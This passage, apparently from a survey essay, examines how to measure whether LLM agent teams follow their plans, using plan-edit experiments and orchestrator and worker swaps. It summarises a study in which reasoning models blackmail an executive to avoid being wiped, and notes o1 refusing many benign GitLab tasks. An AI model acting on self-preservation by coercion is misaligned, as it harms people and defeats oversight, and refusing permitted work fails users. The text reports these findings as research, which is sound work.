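|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4% | 36.5–49.6% | 4.8–21.4% | 0–1.2% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6% | 24.8–39.2% | 13.4–31.2% | 8.6–12.7% | 4.2–11.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4% | 13.3–25.6% | 4.1–15.5% | 5.6–21.2% | 0–3.6% |
| WebArena | 42.2–67.9% | 59.1–68.7% | 39.7–64.1% | 18.4–52.3% | 5.4–32.5% |

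The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three of these benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. The paper's text gives 65.6–69.1% for WebArena, but its results table has 42.2% for Qwen and 61.4% for Gemma. Some figures for the longest plans come from very few runs.

Longer plans would fail this test more often even if the agents were equally careful at every step. An agent that follows each step with an independent probability of 0.85 will follow all of a five-step plan 44% of the time and all of a ten-step plan only 20% of the time. The Mind2Web results seem to roughly fit this pattern. If we take 4.5 and 6.5 steps as the midpoints of the two shorter bands, the results for plans of 4–5 steps predict 26%, 19% and 13% for plans of 6–7 steps with DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma. The actual figures were 31%, 18% and 13%. On ALFWorld, the same calculation predicts 24%, 23% and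 36%, but the actual figures were 21%, 10% and 5%. So for Qwen and Gemma, something other than the number of steps made the longer plans harder to follow. Harder tasks may produce longer plans, and every run had a limit of 24 actions, which a long plan could easily use up.

Plan length also complicates the comparison between the hierarchical and sequential modes. On ALFWorld, hierarchical plans averaged about nine or ten steps, and sequential plans four or five. The models kept 0.8% to 11.4% of their hierarchical plans and 30.5% to 49.4% of their sequential ones.

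The verifier compares each run with the plan the model declared at the start. In sequential mode the agent can revise its plan, so some of the failures may be sensible changes. Requiring every step of a search plan makes even less sense, because the routes are alternatives. If the tomato is in the fridge, the agent has no reason to follow the route that starts at the countertop. Oota and colleagues warn that the figures for search plans aren't comparable with the others.

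Two people also judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs. They agreed on 71, but would have agreed on about 55 by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.35. The verifier agreed with each person nearly as well as they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34, but people often disagree about whether a run kept to its plan. These values also don't rule out that the verifier is stricter than both people. The exact percentages therefore deserve less confidence than the fall from short plans to long ones.

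### What enforcement adds

The enforced runs count as faithful by construction because they start the steps in order, but the agents may not complete those steps. With DeepSeek on SWE-bench, the hierarchical plans averaged nearly 14 steps, and the agents completed about 16% of them.

Sequential plans on the same benchmark had a completion rate of 100%. Oota and colleagues point out, in discussing ALFWorld, that sequential plans are short, but length can't explain a gap this large. DeepSeek's predefined plans on SWE-bench were only about one step longer, and it completed every step in 1% of tasks. The version problem is a more likely explanation, because the sequential program rewrites the remaining steps as it goes, so a step that won't work can be removed from the plan before it counts as a failure. Agents also fixed fewer bugs with the fully completed sequential plans (39.5%) than with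 the mostly uncompleted hierarchical ones (44.2%).

The next table gives task success for the two models that the researchers also tested with repeated attempts. "Three attempts" means a language-model judge picks the most promising of three runs without a plan.

| Benchmark and model | No plan | Plan as context | Three attempts | Enforced, model picks mode | Enforced, best mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
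| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | 44.0% | 48.0% | 52.6% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 53.5% | 54.0% | 66.4% | 66.7% | 79.6% (search) |
| Mind2Web, DeepSeek | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 5.7% (search) |
| Mind2Web, Qwen | 4.2% | 3.6% | 4.4% | 3.4% | 5.2% (search) |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, Qwen | 17.9% | 22.3% | 30.4% | 31.3% | 33.0% (hierarchical) |
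| WebArena, DeepSeek | 45.5% | 47.2% | 45.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (search) |
| WebArena, Qwen | 33.2% | 33.8% | 38.6% | 40.4% | 57.7% (search) |

Adding the plan to the context changed little, and on Mind2Web it made the results slightly worse. The abstract's reported rise from 0.48 to 0.92 on ALFWorld compares DeepSeek's "plan as context" and "best mode" results, but the researchers identified the best mode from its results on these same tasks. When DeepSeek had to pick its own mode, it reached 72.1%. Gemma, which isn't in the table, gained from enforcement on ALFWorld, rising from 15.3% with the plan as context to 60.0% with its best mode.

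The search program runs 3.35 candidate plans per task on average, so it gets extra chances to succeed. The three attempts without a plan are a reasonable control for these extra chances. On ALFWorld, they account for about half of search's advantage over a single attempt for Qwen, but less than a fifth of it for DeepSeek. On WebArena, they account for none of DeepSeek's gain and about a fifth of Qwen's. On SWE-bench, three attempts did slightly better than search for both models, and for Qwen they came within three points of the hierarchical mode. The hierarchical program also makes more model calls than a single agent without a plan, and no control matches its computation exactly.

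So on ALFWorld and WebArena, extra attempts don't explain the whole gain, and better plans probably don't either. On ALFWorld, a language-model judge gave DeepSeek's unenforced and sequential plans the same average quality score (2.84 out of 3), but success was 48% with the unenforced plans and about 64% with the sequential ones. This is decent evidence that the program running the plan matters, but weaker evidence that the gain comes from following the plan's order, since the programs also replan, divide up the work or choose among finished runs.

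### Rules and language-model judges

Fixed rules work well when actions have a standard form, such as "take mug 1 from countertop 2". But much of a team's work is writing text, and no simple rule can determine whether C's draft relies on B's findings. A language model can read both texts and judge whether it does.

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, tested a judge of this kind on true multi-agent runs, in which a manager agent plans and delegates to a search agent. The judge, running on Claude Sonnet 4, scores adherence from 0 to 3 and checks the steps of both the original plan and any new one. On 59 test runs, its scores agreed with human scores in 86.4% of cases and had a correlation of 0.917 with them. The 86.4% treats scores of 1 and 2 as the same, so it doesn't show whether the judge can tell a mostly followed plan from a mostly ignored one. When the judge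 scored the same runs five times, its scores were fairly consistent (0.827 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance).

The judge was less good at identifying individual departures from the plan. It caught 89% of the 65 adherence errors that people had identified, but its precision was only 52%, or about 53 false alarms. Jia and colleagues suggest that some of these are real errors that the human annotators missed. However, the accuracy they report fits the other figures only if the false alarms are among the 281 errors that people had already marked, under other headings. In that case, the judge was mistaking other faults, perhaps a badly formed search, for departures from the plan. Jia and colleagues recommend the judge for debugging where a person reviews each flag, which seems right, but it is less suitable for counting departures.

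Liu and colleagues prefer rules to judges, which they say are costly and may be unstable. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and they agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the rules (0.99 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters). But the sample was the first occurrence of each of the four phases in 80 runs, so every sampled run must have contained all four. The comparison therefore doesn't test the rules on actions outside the plan or on runs that skipped phases. Rules can also be too rigid. Jia and colleagues cite earlier work in which rule-based scoring rejected valid runs that differed from a reference path, while judges tended to overestimate success.

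Raw agreement is a poor way to compare scorers because two scorers can often agree by chance. In *AgentLTL (2026)*, a rule and a language-model judge each checked whether 1,917 answers had support in the agent's tool results, which is a different question from plan adherence. They agreed on 77.6% of the answers. But the rule accepted 20.9% and the judge only 6.4%, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance, and kappa was 0.09. Chance agreement could also be high for any plan step that agents nearly always follow or nearly always skip. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* reports that its authors agreed with their judge on 41 of 50 checks of individual steps, but without knowing how often the steps succeeded, we can't tell how much better than chance that is.

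Annotators seem to agree more when the questions are smaller. For *OSWorld-Pro (2026)*, people labelled each step of an agent's work on a computer with the subgoal it was aimed at (kappa 0.987) and whether it completed that subgoal (kappa 0.940). The two people in the ALFWorld check gave one verdict on a whole run, and their kappa was 0.35. The tasks differ, so the size of the questions may not explain the whole gap. The labels also have to be concrete. "Did B open an official legal source?" is much easier to answer than "Was B planning?" In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents (2026)*, a person and a model labelled 56 steps by the type of behaviour, and the model found planning in 22 of them while the person found it in 11 (kappa 0.22).

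For the bicycle team, code can therefore check who acted, when, and whether a message arrived in full. A judge can check whether the draft uses the findings, with a person rereading a sample of its verdicts. Even a reliable score needs a baseline. One low-effort baseline is the same runs' score against a different sensible plan for the task, which the agents never saw. If the team scores 90% on its own plan and 85% on the other, most of the match comes from steps that almost any plan for the report would contain.

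## Changing the plan while everything else stays the same

We can use an adherence score to learn what a plan causes only if we change the plan and see whether the score changes. To do this, we run the same tasks many times under different plans and keep the models, tools, other instructions and time limits the same. In a system with an orchestrator, a script can replace the plan after the orchestrator writes it and before the orchestrator writes any delegation message.

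Each version of the plan is one arm of the experiment. The bicycle report could have six.

| Arm | What the script puts in the plan's place | What the comparison tells us |
|---|---|---|
| Original | the three steps as written | the baseline for the other arms |
| No plan | nothing | the total effect of having this plan |
| Placebo | three numbered steps, equally long, on how the firm files its reports | how much the content matters, apart from having a list to read |
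| Reworded | the same steps and workers in different words | whether the wording matters by itself |
| Reordered | C drafts first, then A and B check the draft | whether the order of work comes from the text |
| Wrong step | A finds out what motor scooters cost | whether the team carries out a line that doesn't fit the task |

Deleting the plan removes the steps, but it also shortens the prompt and removes the hint that the job has separate parts. The placebo keeps the length and the numbered list, so comparing it with the original plan gives a better estimate of what the steps contribute. The reworded plan tests whether editing alone changes behaviour. If rewording has as large an effect as reordering, we can't attribute the change to the new order.

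Before running an arm, we should check how the plan reaches the workers. Reordering the plan, for example, is useless if the firm keeps the script that holds C back. The route also matters when the plan contains a wrong step. A never sees the firm's request, so it has no reason to doubt an instruction to price scooters. But the orchestrator has seen the request and may change "scooters" back to "bicycles" when it writes A's message. The error would then never reach A, and we couldn't learn from A's correct work how it treats its instructions.

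Let *Y*ᵢ(*p*) be 1 if run *i* under plan *p* shows the behaviour we care about, and 0 if it doesn't. With *n* runs in each arm, the plan effect is a difference between two averages:

Effect(*p*, *q*) = (1/*n*) Σ *Y*ᵢ(*p*) − (1/*n*) Σ *Y*ᵢ(*q*)

*Y* has to measure the same behaviour in both arms, so we score the no-plan runs against the original plan, which those agents never saw. If we scored each arm against its own plan, the scores could differ even if the agents behaved identically. We should also assign runs to arms at random and run both arms at the same time, because websites change from week to week and companies update the models they host.

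### Where these designs come from

Most of these arms have a counterpart in research on whether a model's answer depends on the chain-of-thought reasoning it writes or was already determined. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) edited the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. It mainly used one model with 175 billion parameters, which answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions without tools or other agents.

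One test cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer at once, which is like deleting part or all of a plan. Another put a mistake into one sentence and let the model carry on from there, much like putting a wrong step in a plan. A third replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave the model just as much text to process but no content. The last had a language model reword the reasoning, in case the exact wording carried information that a human reader would miss.

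The model relied on its reasoning much more for some tasks than for others. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer in more than 60% of cases. On three sets of school science questions, it did so in less than 10%. How much the model relied on its reasoning had little to do with whether the reasoning helped. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but the model relied on its reasoning more there than on any other set except AQuA. The dots did not improve accuracy, and reworded reasoning worked about as well as the original.

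Larger models mostly relied less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answer of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than that of the one with 175 billion. The models also relied less on reasoning for easier sums. A plan for an easy job may likewise have little effect on capable workers, because they would have done the job the same way without it.

One method in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) is closer to a planner-executor pipeline. It splits a question into subquestions and answers each separately. Corrupting the reasoning changed the model's final answer most often with this method, so perhaps splitting up the work makes the final answer depend more on the text that passes between the parts. These models are old, but the tests are still in use. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which compares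 how much models rely on their reasoning in different languages, includes all four tests under the same names.

Lanham and colleagues say that each test can rule out one way the reasoning could be unfaithful, but that none can prove it faithful, because the researchers could not independently observe what the model was computing. Plans are easier to check because we can watch what the workers do.

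### Text that the model would not have written

Later work found a problem with inserting text by hand. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models in a fictional office. The model handles a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. In some runs it decides to blackmail him. The researchers tried to steer it away from blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or another option.

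They call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the text at that point, and off-policy if it couldn't. Off-policy sentences had little effect on the blackmail rate, whether the researchers wrote them by hand or took them from another model or another run. On-policy sentences with similar meanings had much larger effects, and in some cases they eliminated the blackmail. The models ignored handwritten sentences in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for on-policy sentences.

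If the workers ignore a wrong step that we typed into the plan, it may be because the text looked out of place. They might still have followed a wrong step that the orchestrator wrote.

Macar and colleagues recommend resampling instead. They keep the reasoning before a chosen sentence and have the model write the rest again 100 times. They then compare how the reasoning ends when the new version starts with the same idea as the original sentence and when it starts with a different one. The comparison is fair because every version continues from identical text, which is the model's only input.

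A model may also bring a deleted idea back a few sentences later, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea stayed away. They define an idea's "resilience" as the number of attempts this takes. Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared easily and had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects when the plan was removed completely. This comparison is less reliable because it uses only the runs in which the idea never came back, and in those runs the model may have been moving away from blackmail for other reasons.

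The warning about handwritten text doesn't hold for maths problems, where the models ignored handwritten sentences less often than on-policy ones (9.2% against 32.3%). Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

We can resample a plan by having the orchestrator write it 200 times for the same request. We then sort the plans by the feature we care about, such as whether A should check ten shops or three, and run the workers on each. This way, we only test plans that the orchestrator could have sent. But if 199 of the 200 plans call for ten shops, we have almost nothing to compare. Plans that differ in one feature also tend to differ in others, so the plans with ten shops may be longer and more cautious throughout. A hand edit changes only the one line. An effect is much more believable if it appears with both methods.

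I suspect the warning matters more for orchestrators than for workers. Macar and colleagues edited reasoning that the model would read as its own, and an orchestrator also rereads its own plan. A worker always receives text from another source, so an edited message may look no more unusual to it than any other.

### High adherence and a small effect

Suppose the bicycle plan has the workers start with primary sources (manufacturers' own sites and the text of the law) before turning to comparison sites and news articles. We label each run by the kind of source the workers open first. They open primary sources first in 90% of runs with the plan and 82% of runs without it.

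Adherence is high, but the plan effect is only 8 percentage points.

An effect this small is also hard to detect. With 100 runs in each arm, the 95% confidence interval goes from about −2 to 18 points, so the plan might have no effect at all. The usual approximation for the number of runs we need in each arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With *p*₁ = 0.90 and *p*₂ = 0.82, the required sample size is 7.84 × 0.2376 / 0.0064, or about 290 runs per arm.

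Each of the 290 observations must be a run of the whole team, because workers in the same run share a plan and an orchestrator and so aren't independent. The runs should cover different tasks, because with a single task we would learn only about that task. If we use the same set of tasks in both arms and compare the results task by task, we usually need fewer runs, because some tasks lead to the same route under any plan.

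### Plans that go against habit

The experiment above could show only a limited effect, because the workers take the planned route in 82% of runs anyway. Even a plan they obeyed perfectly could raise that figure by only 18 percentage points.

A plan that contradicts the default workflow leaves much more room for a measurable effect. Suppose we reverse the instruction, so that the workers should start with comparison sites and news articles. Without a plan, they do this in 18% of runs. If they do it in 70% with the reversed plan, the effect is 52 points, even though adherence has dropped from 90% to 70%. By the same formula, detecting this effect takes about a dozen runs per arm, but the formula is rough for such small numbers and twenty would be safer. If they still do it in only about 18% of runs, the plan isn't affecting where they start.

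The contrary plan has to be reasonable. If C refuses to draft the report before anyone has done research, C may just be showing good judgement, and we can't infer that it would ignore a sensible plan. Starting with comparison sites is unusual for these workers but harmless.

The 52 points measure how much the text can change what the workers do when it conflicts with their habits, while the 8 points measure how much the original plan adds in ordinary runs. The manager who strikes out the legal research should care more about the 52 points, because she is giving the team an unusual instruction.

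### Eight plans for one programming agent

Liu and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind on SWE-agent, the programming agent discussed earlier. SWE-agent is a single agent. Its developers wrote the plan, which is the same for every bug and stays in the agent's instructions throughout the run.

The current version of the study covers 21,120 trajectories from four models under eight plan settings. The tasks are the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified and about 30 from a harder set, SWE-bench Pro. An earlier version had 16,991 trajectories, about one run for each combination of task, model and setting. The larger total is consistent with one run of each setting plus two repeats of the standard plan.

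| Plan setting | What happened to success on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Standard: find the code, reproduce the bug, patch, validate | 64.8% for Devstral-small, 56.3% for GPT-5 mini, 39.4% for DeepSeek-R1, 38.4% for DeepSeek-V3 |
| No plan | fell slightly for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, and more for the DeepSeek models |
| Reproduction removed | fell for all four |
| Validation removed | fell a lot for GPT-5 mini, less for Devstral-small, slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
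| Running the project's existing tests added at the start and end | fell for DeepSeek-V3, and barely changed for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini |
| Summary of changes added at the end | barely changed, except for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patching moved before reproduction | fell moderately for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, and barely changed for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | rose across the models |

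DeepSeek-R1 did badly under several of the edited plans. The reason, which I discuss below, may be unrelated to planning.

Leaving a phase out of the plan had the clearest effect on behaviour. When the plan lacked the reproduction phase, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently than they did with no plan. Without a plan, these models fall back on habits that include reproduction, but when given a three-phase plan, they seem to treat the missing phase as unwanted. This helps to explain how an incomplete plan could do more harm than no plan.

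The damage depended on what each model would otherwise have done. GPT-5 mini uses validation to catch wrong patches and try again, so its performance fell a lot when the plan left that phase out. DeepSeek-V3 tends to skip validation when it has no plan, so leaving the phase out hurt it less. It did worse when the plan called for running the existing tests, probably because their long output drew it into fixing the test set-up.

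Under the reordered plan, DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from finding the code to patching it, as the new order required. This is weak evidence that the text had any effect, because the model mostly does the same without a plan. It fixed 196 bugs under the reordered plan and 191 under the standard one, but this gain disappeared among the bugs whose outcome was stable across repeated runs.

The new order differed from Devstral-small's usual one, and the agent kept reproducing the bug before patching. Its order score on the bugs it fixed fell from 0.99 to 0.75 because the researchers were now scoring much the same behavior against a different plan. They think agents override an order that works less well, which is plausible, since reproducing a bug first helps to locate it. If so, we can't tell from this result whether Devstral-small ignores the order of any plan or only of a bad one.

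The reminders improved success across the models and raised DeepSeek-V3's compliance. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' earlier suspicion that a plan loses influence as files and error messages fill the context. However, none of the eight settings was a placebo, such as a message every five steps telling the agent only to keep its goal in mind. Such a message might have helped too.

### How much of this is chance

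When the researchers ran the standard plan three times, the results differed significantly between runs. They used McNemar's test, which checks whether one run did better on most of the tasks where two runs had different outcomes. Ordinary randomness should produce about as many gains as losses, so a significant result suggests that something besides the plan had changed, perhaps the hosted model. The possibility of such a change is a good reason to run the arms of the experiment at the same time.

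For GPT-5 mini, 401 of the 500 bugs had the same outcome in all three runs, compared with 323 for DeepSeek-V3, 308 for Devstral-small and 287 for DeepSeek-R1. So more than four in ten of DeepSeek-R1's bugs were fixed in some runs but not others, although the plan stayed the same.

Liu and colleagues repeated their comparisons on the stable bugs only and found the same general patterns. This removes much of the noise, but not all of it. An agent that can fix a certain bug one time in five will fail three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and the bug will count as stably unfixed. If the agent then happens to fix it without a plan, the fix will look like an effect of removing the plan. The researchers suspect something like this happened in the runs where the plan had no validation phase. A few agents in those runs fixed bugs they had never fixed before, but they had validated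 their patches anyway.

The size of the experiment also limits what it can detect. With 500 bugs per arm and a success rate near 38%, a simple comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more, and DeepSeek-V3 gained one point from reordering. Comparing results bug by bug can detect smaller differences.

SWE-bench Pro tested whether the models had merely memorised how to fix well-known bugs. Compliance was 13% lower on this benchmark on average. The agents gave up early on reproducing bugs and often validated with existing tests instead of writing new ones, and the DeepSeek models spent most of their effort switching between finding code and patching it.

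The researchers began with 266 Python tasks and kept only those that at least one model had solved under the standard plan. This favours the standard plan because it excludes tasks that the models could solve only without it. With about 30 tasks per arm, a simple comparison of success rates can reliably detect only differences of roughly 30 percentage points or more. The results are therefore better evidence about how agents work on unfamiliar bugs than about which plan is best.

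### Plans that help agents that don't follow them

The DeepSeek models followed the plan only loosely, but their performance dropped the most without it. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to agents stopping too early when they had no plan.

An agent can follow its plan less often than another agent and still be more affected by it. Suppose one agent validates its patches in 60% of runs with the plan and 20% without it, while another does so in 98% and 95%. The plan raises the first agent's validation rate by 40 points and the second's by only 3, so the first could easily lose more when we take the plan away.

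We can't learn whether a plan helps by checking whether runs that follow it succeed more often, because the difficulty of the bug affects both compliance and success. GPT-5 mini follows the plan more closely on hard bugs, which it also tends to fail on. As a result, its compliance was slightly higher on the bugs it failed to fix (0.77) than on those it fixed (0.75). Among the hardest bugs alone, compliance was higher on the bugs it fixed (0.83) than on those it didn't (0.68).

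DeepSeek-R1 is the most striking example of a plan helping without close adherence, but its results are hard to trust. When the researchers removed the reproduction phase, the model wrote tool calls in plain text instead of the fixed format the software needed in 349 cases. When they added a summary at the end of the plan, it made the same error in 413 cases. The software ended a run after repeated errors. A summary at the end of the job shouldn't affect how an agent looks for a bug, so I doubt the content of the new plans was to blame.

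A run that ends this way looks like one in which the agent skipped most of the plan and failed to fix the bug, however the model interpreted the plan. Testing a reworded plan would have been useful, because if new wording alone had triggered the malformed calls, we would know that the missing phase wasn't the cause. If the same fault ended some of the no-plan runs early, it would help to explain why DeepSeek-R1's trajectories became smaller without the plan. The evidence that plans help even when agents don't follow them closely would then come mainly from DeepSeek-V3, whose success also fell.

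### When the plan has to pass through a message

SWE-agent reads its plan directly, but in the bicycle team the orchestrator also has to include an edit in the delegation message. Suppose it does so in 80% of runs, and a changed message makes the worker 70 percentage points more likely to do the new thing. If the plan affects the worker only through the message and the two steps are independent, editing the plan makes the worker 0.8 × 70, or 56, points more likely to do the new thing.

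If the effect is small, the orchestrator may have failed to pass the change on, or the worker may have ignored it. To find out which, we can save the messages and add an arm in which we edit the message directly and leave the plan alone. The gap between the two arms shows how much the orchestrator lost or restored when passing the plan on.

Deleting the plan also removes less in a team than with a single agent. An orchestrator with no written plan still has to give A and B something to do, and it may divide the work in the same way. If it does, the no-plan arm measures only the effect of writing the plan down. To remove the division of labour as well, we would have to send every worker only the firm's request.

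An orchestrator that can revise its plan, as Magentic-One's can, may also undo our edit partway through a run, much as the reasoning models brought back deleted ideas. We should count how often this happens but keep those runs in the average. Dropping them would leave only the runs in which the orchestrator happened to keep the edit.

Finally, the effect on the team may differ from the effect on each worker. Suppose we edit the plan to move the legal research from B to A, and the orchestrator removes it from B's message but doesn't add it to A's. Both workers then follow their messages, but neither does the legal research.

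## Replacing the planner or the workers

In published experiments on teams of agents, researchers rarely edit only the plan. More often, they replace the orchestrator's model or the workers' model and compare how many tasks the team completes. These swaps are easy to run, but replacing the orchestrator changes much more than the plan.

### Strong and weak planners with strong and weak workers

In the basic design, we pair a weak and a strong planner with a weak and a strong set of workers, and run all four combinations on the same tasks. Suppose the bicycle firm does this with 100 requests for market reports, and the weak planner often sends worker A to out-of-date catalogues.

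| | Weak workers | Strong workers |
|---|---|---|
| Weak planner | 20% good reports, 90% of steps followed | 70% good reports, 55% of steps followed |
| Strong planner | 60% good reports, 90% of steps followed | 75% good reports, 90% of steps followed |

The strong planner adds 40 points with weak workers and 5 with strong ones, so the planner's main effect, the average of the two gains, is 22.5 points. Strong workers add 50 points with the weak planner and 15 with the strong one, so the workers' main effect is 32.5 points. The interaction is the difference between the planner's two gains, 5 − 40 = −35 points.

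The interaction is negative because the strong workers repair the poor plans. For example, they notice that a catalogue is old and look for current prices. They write far more good reports than the weak workers do from the same plans, and they do it by following fewer of the steps. A firm that tested only strong workers would conclude that the plan hardly matters, although it matters a great deal when the workers are weak.

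The interaction can also be positive, for example if the strong planner's plans call for skills that the weak workers lack. Some negative interactions occur without any repair, because a team that already succeeds 95% of the time has little room to improve.

Estimating the interaction as precisely as the planner's main effect takes four times as many runs. With 100 runs in each cell of the table, the 95% confidence interval is about ±9 points for the main effect and ±18 points for the interaction.

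Published experiments that pair different planners with different workers mostly don't show workers repairing poor plans. *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark of planner-executor systems, found that a weak planner did more damage than a weak executor. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the planner, the utility score was about 30% with either Gemini 2.0 Flash or the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash as the executor. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner, the score reached about 50% even with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the executor. This result may depend on what the executors could read, because an executor that saw only its own step and never the user's request would have little chance to repair a plan.

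*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) varied the sizes of the orchestrator and the workers on GAIA, a set of questions that call for tools such as a web browser or a file reader. When allowed to reason at length before answering, an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters scored 23.0% with 1.7-billion-parameter workers, 23.0% with 8-billion-parameter workers and 23.6% with 32-billion-parameter workers. The paper concludes that such teams are "planner-limited rather than executor-limited".

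These scores are consistent with the 165 questions in GAIA's public validation set, where the gap between 23.0% and 23.6% is one question. A simple comparison of two such scores has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the workers' size may well change the score by several points. The orchestrator's extra reasoning could also have improved any of its decisions, including those it made after writing the plan.

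### What comes with a new orchestrator

In the bicycle team, a stronger orchestrator might write the same three steps as a weaker one and still get a better report. It might request B's findings again if they arrived cut off, or keep the team working until C's draft included prices. Replacing the orchestrator changes the routing, the wording of instructions, error recovery, the decision to stop and the final answer along with the plan.

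Fourney and colleagues found a 31% drop on GAIA's validation set when they replaced Magentic-One's orchestrator with a plain group chat. The change removed the plan, but also the record of facts, the progress checks, the loop detection and the explicit instructions to workers. Any of these could account for the drop.

The 31% drop from removing the ledgers must be relative, because removing one worker, FileSurfer, lowered performance by 39%, and the full Magentic-One system solved only 32.3% of GAIA's test questions. If the full system did about as well on the validation set, removing the ledgers lowered its score by about 10 percentage points, with a rough interval of 10 points either way. Comparing results question by question would probably give a more precise estimate.

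Removing a worker from Magentic-One can also change the plan, since the orchestrator writes its plan from a description of the team. The remaining agents found other ways to do the missing workers' tasks. When Coder and ComputerTerminal were missing, FileSurfer read a program and predicted what it would print. When FileSurfer was missing, the agents looked for a website that could open a PDF.

Fourney and colleagues also tested o1-preview in the orchestrator's outer loop, and the score on GAIA's 300 test questions rose from 32.3% (±5.3) to 38.0% (±5.5). The 5.7-point difference has an interval of about −2 to 13. They gave o1-preview to Coder too, so any gain could come from better code as easily as from better plans. Changing the model can also introduce new refusals. On WebArena, o1 refused 26% of the GitLab tasks, including a request to create a group with three named members.

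In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), the workers operate a computer and all run on the small model Qwen3.5-4B, while the manager's model varies. A single agent succeeded 25.0% of the time. The team did better with every manager tested, reaching 58.3% with the best one, Claude Opus 4.6. That 33-point gain is over a single agent, so it doesn't show how much a strong manager adds over a weak one. The paper also found that revising the plan during the run was important.

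An orchestrator can affect results without writing a plan. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that turns a plain-language request into a formal planning problem. A conventional planning program solves the problem, another program checks the solution, and the orchestrator only chooses which repair agent to call after a failure. The researchers replaced a large prompted orchestrator model with a small one trained on earlier runs that had ended in a valid plan. Success was at least as high as with GPT-5-mini, and the number of model calls per run fell by 40% to 50%. The researchers also enlarged the pool of agents from 13 to 21 and used fixed rules for three easy choices, so the new model may not account for the whole reduction.

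### More than twenty models in the orchestrator's role

In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept seven workers on GPT-4 and GPT-4o and tried over twenty models as the orchestrator, all with the same prompts and a limit of 20 steps.

The researchers built their 679 tasks using a group of agents that starts from a known answer, works out which steps would lead to it, and writes the tool results that the workers will find along the way. Each task therefore comes with a reference schedule listing the workers in the order they should act. They scored how well the orchestrator's actual sequence of workers overlapped with this schedule. The table shows seven of the models.

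| Orchestrator | Match to reference schedule | Successful steps | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.4% | 60.8% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.3% | 53.3% | 44.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 80.1% | 42.9% | 29.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.2% | 39.3% | 36.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 51.4% | 31.8% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 | 33.3% | 25.1% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 31.6% | 7.4% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet matched the schedule best and had the most successful steps, yet it solved no more tasks than the older and smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. If every model attempted each task once, the margins of error are about 3 to 4 points, so the gap between Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro is unlikely to be due to chance. Calling the right workers in the right order evidently isn't enough, because the orchestrator also has to ask them good questions, combine their answers and finish within 20 steps.

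The schedule score doesn't measure adherence to a plan, because the people who built the tasks supplied the reference and no orchestrator had read it. An orchestrator could carry out its own plan perfectly and still score badly if it found another way to the answer.

Zhu and colleagues also found that some models did worse as orchestrators when they reasoned more. GPT-5 completed 30.2% of steps correctly on its low reasoning setting and 25.1% on high, and the low setting used about 69% fewer tokens. They think the model's own reasoning crowds out the instructions and the workers' reports. By contrast, *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* found that reasoning in the orchestrator helped a lot. The two papers used different models, tasks and measures, so both may be right, but neither result supports a general rule about how much orchestrators should reason.

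One of their checks bears on worker swaps. They tracked the orchestrator's uncertainty about whom to call next, using entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of choosing worker *i*, so *H* is 0 when the choice is certain and about 2.8 when all seven workers are equally likely. They then fitted a curve to the rise and fall of *H* during a run. When they replaced the workers' intermediate outputs with correct evidence, the swings in the fitted curve shrank from 3.16 to 0.49. Because 3.16 is larger than the highest possible entropy, it is best read as a loose index. Still, the drop suggests that the same orchestrator chooses differently when its workers report different things. Swapping the workers in such a team will therefore also change the instructions they receive.

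### Several teams with different plans

*Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to varying only the plan. Its system, M1-Parallel, runs several complete Magentic-One teams on the same question at once, each with its own initial plan. It either stops at the first answer or has a model read all the transcripts and settle on an answer.

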